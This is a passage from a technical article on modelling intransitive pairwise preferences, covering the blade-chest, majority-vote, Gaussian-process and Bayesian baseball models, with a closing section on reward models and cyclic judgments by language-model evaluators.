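The man who thinks a difference of four eggs is unlucky had preferences of strength 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6 around the loop. With only three options and equal weights, the circular part is the same in every comparison, so it is 6/3 = 2.

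| Comparison | Strength | Circular part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three eggs over one | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| One egg over five | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Five eggs over three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The remainders add up to zero, so each one equals the difference between two options' scores. When every pair has the same weight, an option's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of options. Three eggs score (1 − 3)/3 = −2/3, while one egg and five eggs each score 1/3. The best-fitting single scale puts three eggs last, although he prefers them to one egg.

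The sums of squares of the two parts add up to the sum of squares of the original strengths, which is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The circular part accounts for 12 of this and the scores for 2, so a single scale explains only a seventh of his preferences. Jiang and colleagues think every ranking should come with a "certificate of reliability" of this kind.

The same arithmetic determines whether a set of exchange rates allows a profit. Suppose one apple trades for two pears, one pear for two plums, and one plum for a third of an apple. A trader who makes all three exchanges in turn converts one apple into 2 × 2 × 1/3 = 4/3 apples. Jiang and colleagues note that, if every pair of goods can be exchanged, a consistent set of prices exists exactly when no cycle of three exchanges yields a gain or a loss. This means that the logarithms of the rates around each cycle must add up to zero.

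Preferences can have a circular part without being cyclic. Suppose someone always chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, and the analyst records each choice as +1 or −1. The sum around the loop is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the circular part is 1/3 in each comparison and accounts for a ninth of the total square. It appears because no scores for A, B and C can make all three margins equal to 1. With three options, there is a cycle only if the circular part is larger in size than every remainder of the opposite sign, as the man's 2 is larger than his −1.

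Chance also produces circular parts. If the margins among n options are pure noise of equal variance, the circular part accounts on average for (n − 2)/n of the sum of the squared margins, which is a third for three options and 80% for ten. So whether the circular part is larger than chance would produce matters more than its share. If three options are equally good and each pair is compared 30 times, the circular part of the log odds will typically be about 0.2 in either direction. The two-thirds cycle has a circular part of 0.69, so 30 comparisons of each pair would usually be enough to detect it.

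With more options, the reliability of a single ranking also depends on where the cycles are. Jiang and colleagues imagine food lovers who agree that caviar, foie gras and truffles are better than hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, but whose majority preferences are cyclic within each group. A single ranking would then be reliable for comparing foods from different groups, but not foods within the same group.

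Checking triangles can miss inconsistencies when some pairs have not been compared. Suppose judges compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, and the first option wins by 1 each time. No triangle has all three of its pairs compared, so there are none to check, but the margins around the cycle add up to 4 instead of 0. Jiang and colleagues call such cycles harmonic. They prove that if every pair has been compared and the margins around every triangle add up to zero, some set of scores fits the data perfectly.

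### Models that can predict a cycle

To predict a cycle, the analyst can replace the difference in scores with a function of both options:

log odds that i beats j = M(i, j), where M(j, i) = −M(i, j).

This is the same symmetry as in SSB utility, applied to the chance of choosing an option. A model with a separate number for every pair could fit any set of percentages, but it could not predict the result for a pair that nobody had compared. It would also need 105 numbers for fifteen baseball teams, compared with 14 under Bradley-Terry, where one team's score is set to zero. The models below assume some pattern in M, so they need fewer numbers than one per pair.

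Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims introduced the blade-chest model in 2016. Each player has a blade b for attack and a chest c for defence, both of which are lists of d numbers. In one version,

M(i, j) = b(i)·c(j) − b(j)·c(i) + r(i) − r(j),

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In another version, a player gains an advantage when its blade is close to the opponent's chest and the opponent's blade is far from its own. Rock-paper-scissors then needs only two dimensions, with rock's blade at scissors' chest, scissors' blade at paper's chest and paper's blade at rock's chest.

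In the first version, a single number for each blade and chest is enough to reproduce any cycle of three. For the man with the eggs, the r terms can be zero:

| Option | Blade | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Three eggs | 1 | 0 |
| One egg | 0 | 1 |
| Five eggs | −2 | −3 |

For three eggs against one, the formula gives 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1. For one against five it gives 0 × (−3) − (−2) × 1 = 2, and for five against three it gives (−2) × 0 − 1 × (−3) = 3. If his strengths of preference are also the log odds of his choices, he takes three eggs over one 73% of the time, one over five 88% of the time, and five over three 95% of the time.

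Larger sets of options may need more dimensions, and *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) notes that very little is known about how many to use. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) builds on the blade-chest model by giving each player one list of strengths. One part of the formula turns the list into an overall score, and another describes how two players' strengths interact.

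Rahul Makhijani and Johan Ugander's majority-vote model is closer to the students who chose marriage partners on three attributes. Each option has a score on each attribute, which gives a probability q of winning on that attribute. An option wins overall if it wins on most of them. With three attributes,

P(i beats j) = q₁q₂q₃ + (1 − q₁)q₂q₃ + q₁(1 − q₂)q₃ + q₁q₂(1 − q₃).

Suppose being one place higher on an attribute gives four-to-one odds of winning on it, or an 80% chance. Two places then give sixteen-to-one odds, or 94%. Partner x is one place above y on intelligence and wealth and two places below on looks, so x beats y 66% of the time. Likewise, y beats z and z beats x 66% of the time. This is almost exactly the cycle for which Bradley-Terry predicted 50% for every pair.

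These models learn about each option from its own comparisons, so they can't predict choices involving a new one. Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, predict from the features of the options instead. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, here over the possible forms of M. Its kernel specifies how much the result of one comparison should affect the prediction for another. If k measures how similar two options are, Chau and colleagues link the comparison of A with B to the comparison of C with D by

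k(A, C) × k(B, D) − k(A, D) × k(B, C).

Suppose A and C have a similarity of 0.9, as do B and D, while A and D have a similarity of 0.1, as do B and C. The kernel is then 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.8, so if A beats B, C probably beats D. Swapping C and D changes the kernel to −0.8, which reverses the prediction.

An older method assumes that each option has a utility and adds similarities instead of multiplying them, so seeing A beat B raises the prediction for A against every other opponent. When similarities are multiplied, that result has almost no effect on A's predicted chances against opponents that don't resemble B. Chau and colleagues prove that, given a suitable measure of similarity, their method can approximate essentially any continuous M, with or without cycles.

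Spearing and colleagues add an adjustment θ to Bradley-Terry for each pair of baseball teams:

M(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + θ(i, j).

To limit its complexity, the model groups pairs that share the same adjustment and teams that share the same skill. A Bayesian procedure estimates the numbers of groups along with everything else. If all the adjustments are zero, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. For the 2018 season, Bradley-Terry had a prior probability of 14% and a posterior probability of approximately zero. The results favoured a single size of adjustment, which could help either team in a pair or be absent.

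In that season, Baltimore won 11 of its 19 games against Tampa Bay, although Tampa Bay was the stronger team overall. The model's odds of Baltimore beating Tampa Bay were about 2.2 times those from Bradley-Terry. The model also ranked Tampa Bay fifth instead of sixth, because it treated the losses to Baltimore as partly specific to that pairing.

### Better predictions or fitted noise

A more flexible model will almost always fit past comparisons better, so the useful test is how well it predicts comparisons left out of the fitting. Spearing and colleagues fitted each model to 70% of the games in an American League season and predicted the other 30%, repeating this with 100 random splits for each of nine seasons. They measured log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual result. Lower is better, and giving each team a probability of 1/2 in every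 game scores 0.693. The table shows their results averaged over the nine seasons.

| Model | Reduction in log-loss compared with coin tossing | Reduction relative to Bradley-Terry's | Seasons whose 95% interval included doing worse than a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.017 | 1 | 0 |
| Blade-chest | 0.021 | 1.2 times | 4 |
| Majority vote | 0.022 | 1.3 times | 0 |
| Spearing and colleagues | 0.047 | 2.8 times | 0 |

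All the gains are small in absolute terms because baseball games are hard to predict. The new model typically gave the actual result a probability of 52.4%, compared with 50.9% for Bradley-Terry. A model that correctly predicted the two-thirds cycle would reduce log-loss by 0.057 relative to giving each side a 50% chance, while Bradley-Terry would not reduce it at all.

The blade-chest model did slightly better than Bradley-Terry on average but was much less reliable, which suggests that it sometimes fitted noise. Teams from different divisions met only five to seven times a season. If two evenly matched teams play six games, one of them will win at least five by luck 22% of the time. A flexible model can treat such a result as a lasting advantage. Grouping the pairs reduces this risk, because an adjustment then needs support from several pairings. The random splits also meant that every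 model was trained on games played after the ones it predicted, so the results do not show how well any of them would forecast the rest of a season.

Chau and colleagues tested their method on animal contests, American football and citations between computer science papers, where the task was to predict which of two papers cited the other. They compared it with the older utility-based Gaussian process and with a logistic regression on the features of both competitors, but not with Bradley-Terry itself. The regression is linear and is trained on each contest in both orders, so in effect it gives each competitor a single score.

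| Correct predictions | Gaussian process that allows cycles | Gaussian process with utilities | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon fights | 78% | 51% | 71% |
| Flat lizard contests | 83% | 80% | 77% |
| American football, 19 seasons | 59% | 51% | 65% |
| Citations | 74% | 66% | 62% |

The method that allows cycles beat the utility-based one on all four datasets, though not significantly for the chameleons. These results do not establish that violations of a single ranking are everywhere in real preference data, though Chau and colleagues take them as support for that view. The regression, which cannot produce a cycle, made the best predictions for football. For the chameleons, it closed most of the gap between the two Gaussian processes, so much of the utility-based method's failure there was unrelated to cycles. Citations can hardly form cycles, since papers mostly cite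 earlier ones and publication date would serve as a score. In simulations where a single ranking was correct and data were scarce, the utility-based method predicted better.

The newest work tries to control the fitting of noise directly. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, let M take any form but limit its nuclear norm, a measure of size that favours tables built from a few simple patterns. The best fit under this limit is a convex problem, so a computer can find it without getting stuck at an inferior solution. Lee and Chen criticise the blade-chest model for lacking this guarantee and Spearing and colleagues' method for being too slow with many players. They also prove that, with n players, the mean squared error of the estimated win probabilities is at most a constant times

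C / √(pn),

where p reflects how often pairs meet and C how complicated the true pattern may be. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. With the same p and C, four times as many players would halve the bound.

Lee and Chen report that their method predicts better than Bradley-Terry where results are intransitive and also predicts well where they are largely transitive. Their data come from professional tennis and the computer game StarCraft II, whose players choose among combat units with different strengths. In their best predictive model for StarCraft II, over 70% of triplets of players violated stochastic transitivity.

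Lee and Chen's 70% figure counts triplets that fail a stricter condition than weak stochastic transitivity, so these triplets need not all be cycles. The condition requires every player to do at least as well against a lower-ranked opponent as against a higher-ranked one. If each pair's win rate were drawn independently at random, 75% of triplets would fail the condition, including the 25% that would form cycles. Errors in the estimated win rates could therefore account for part of the 70%.

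### Pooled raters and language models

A model may accurately fit a cycle in pooled answers without describing any rater's preferences. Suppose three raters each hold a different one of the rankings that the adviser used on different days. Their pooled answers form the two-thirds cycle, which a blade-chest model would fit perfectly, although each rater's preferences are transitive. If the analyst records who gave each answer, she can fit separate scores for each rater and see whether the cycle disappears. Otherwise, she cannot distinguish these raters from three people who share a cyclic preference and answer against it a third of the time.

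Developers of language models face this problem when they train on people's choices between pairs of answers. They typically fit a reward model, which gives each answer a Bradley-Terry score, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. In 2025 Yifan Zhang and co-authors proposed a general preference model that scores answers in pairs, so it can represent cycles. When the choices come from many raters, such a model may reproduce a cycle that comes only from disagreement among them. It also doesn't settle which answer the language model should produce, since every answer in a cycle loses to another. A maximal lottery would address this by assigning each answer a probability.

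Language models are also used to compare other systems' answers, and Yi Xu and co-authors reported in 2025 that these models' judgments can be intransitive. If an evaluator saves effort by comparing every system with one baseline, the ranking can then depend on which baseline is used. Suppose a judge prefers system A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in two thirds of comparisons. With A as the baseline, C wins two thirds of its comparisons and B only one third, so the ranking is C, A, B. With B as the baseline it is A, B, C, and with C it is B, C, A. If the judge instead compares every pair equally often, all three systems get the same Bradley-Terry score.
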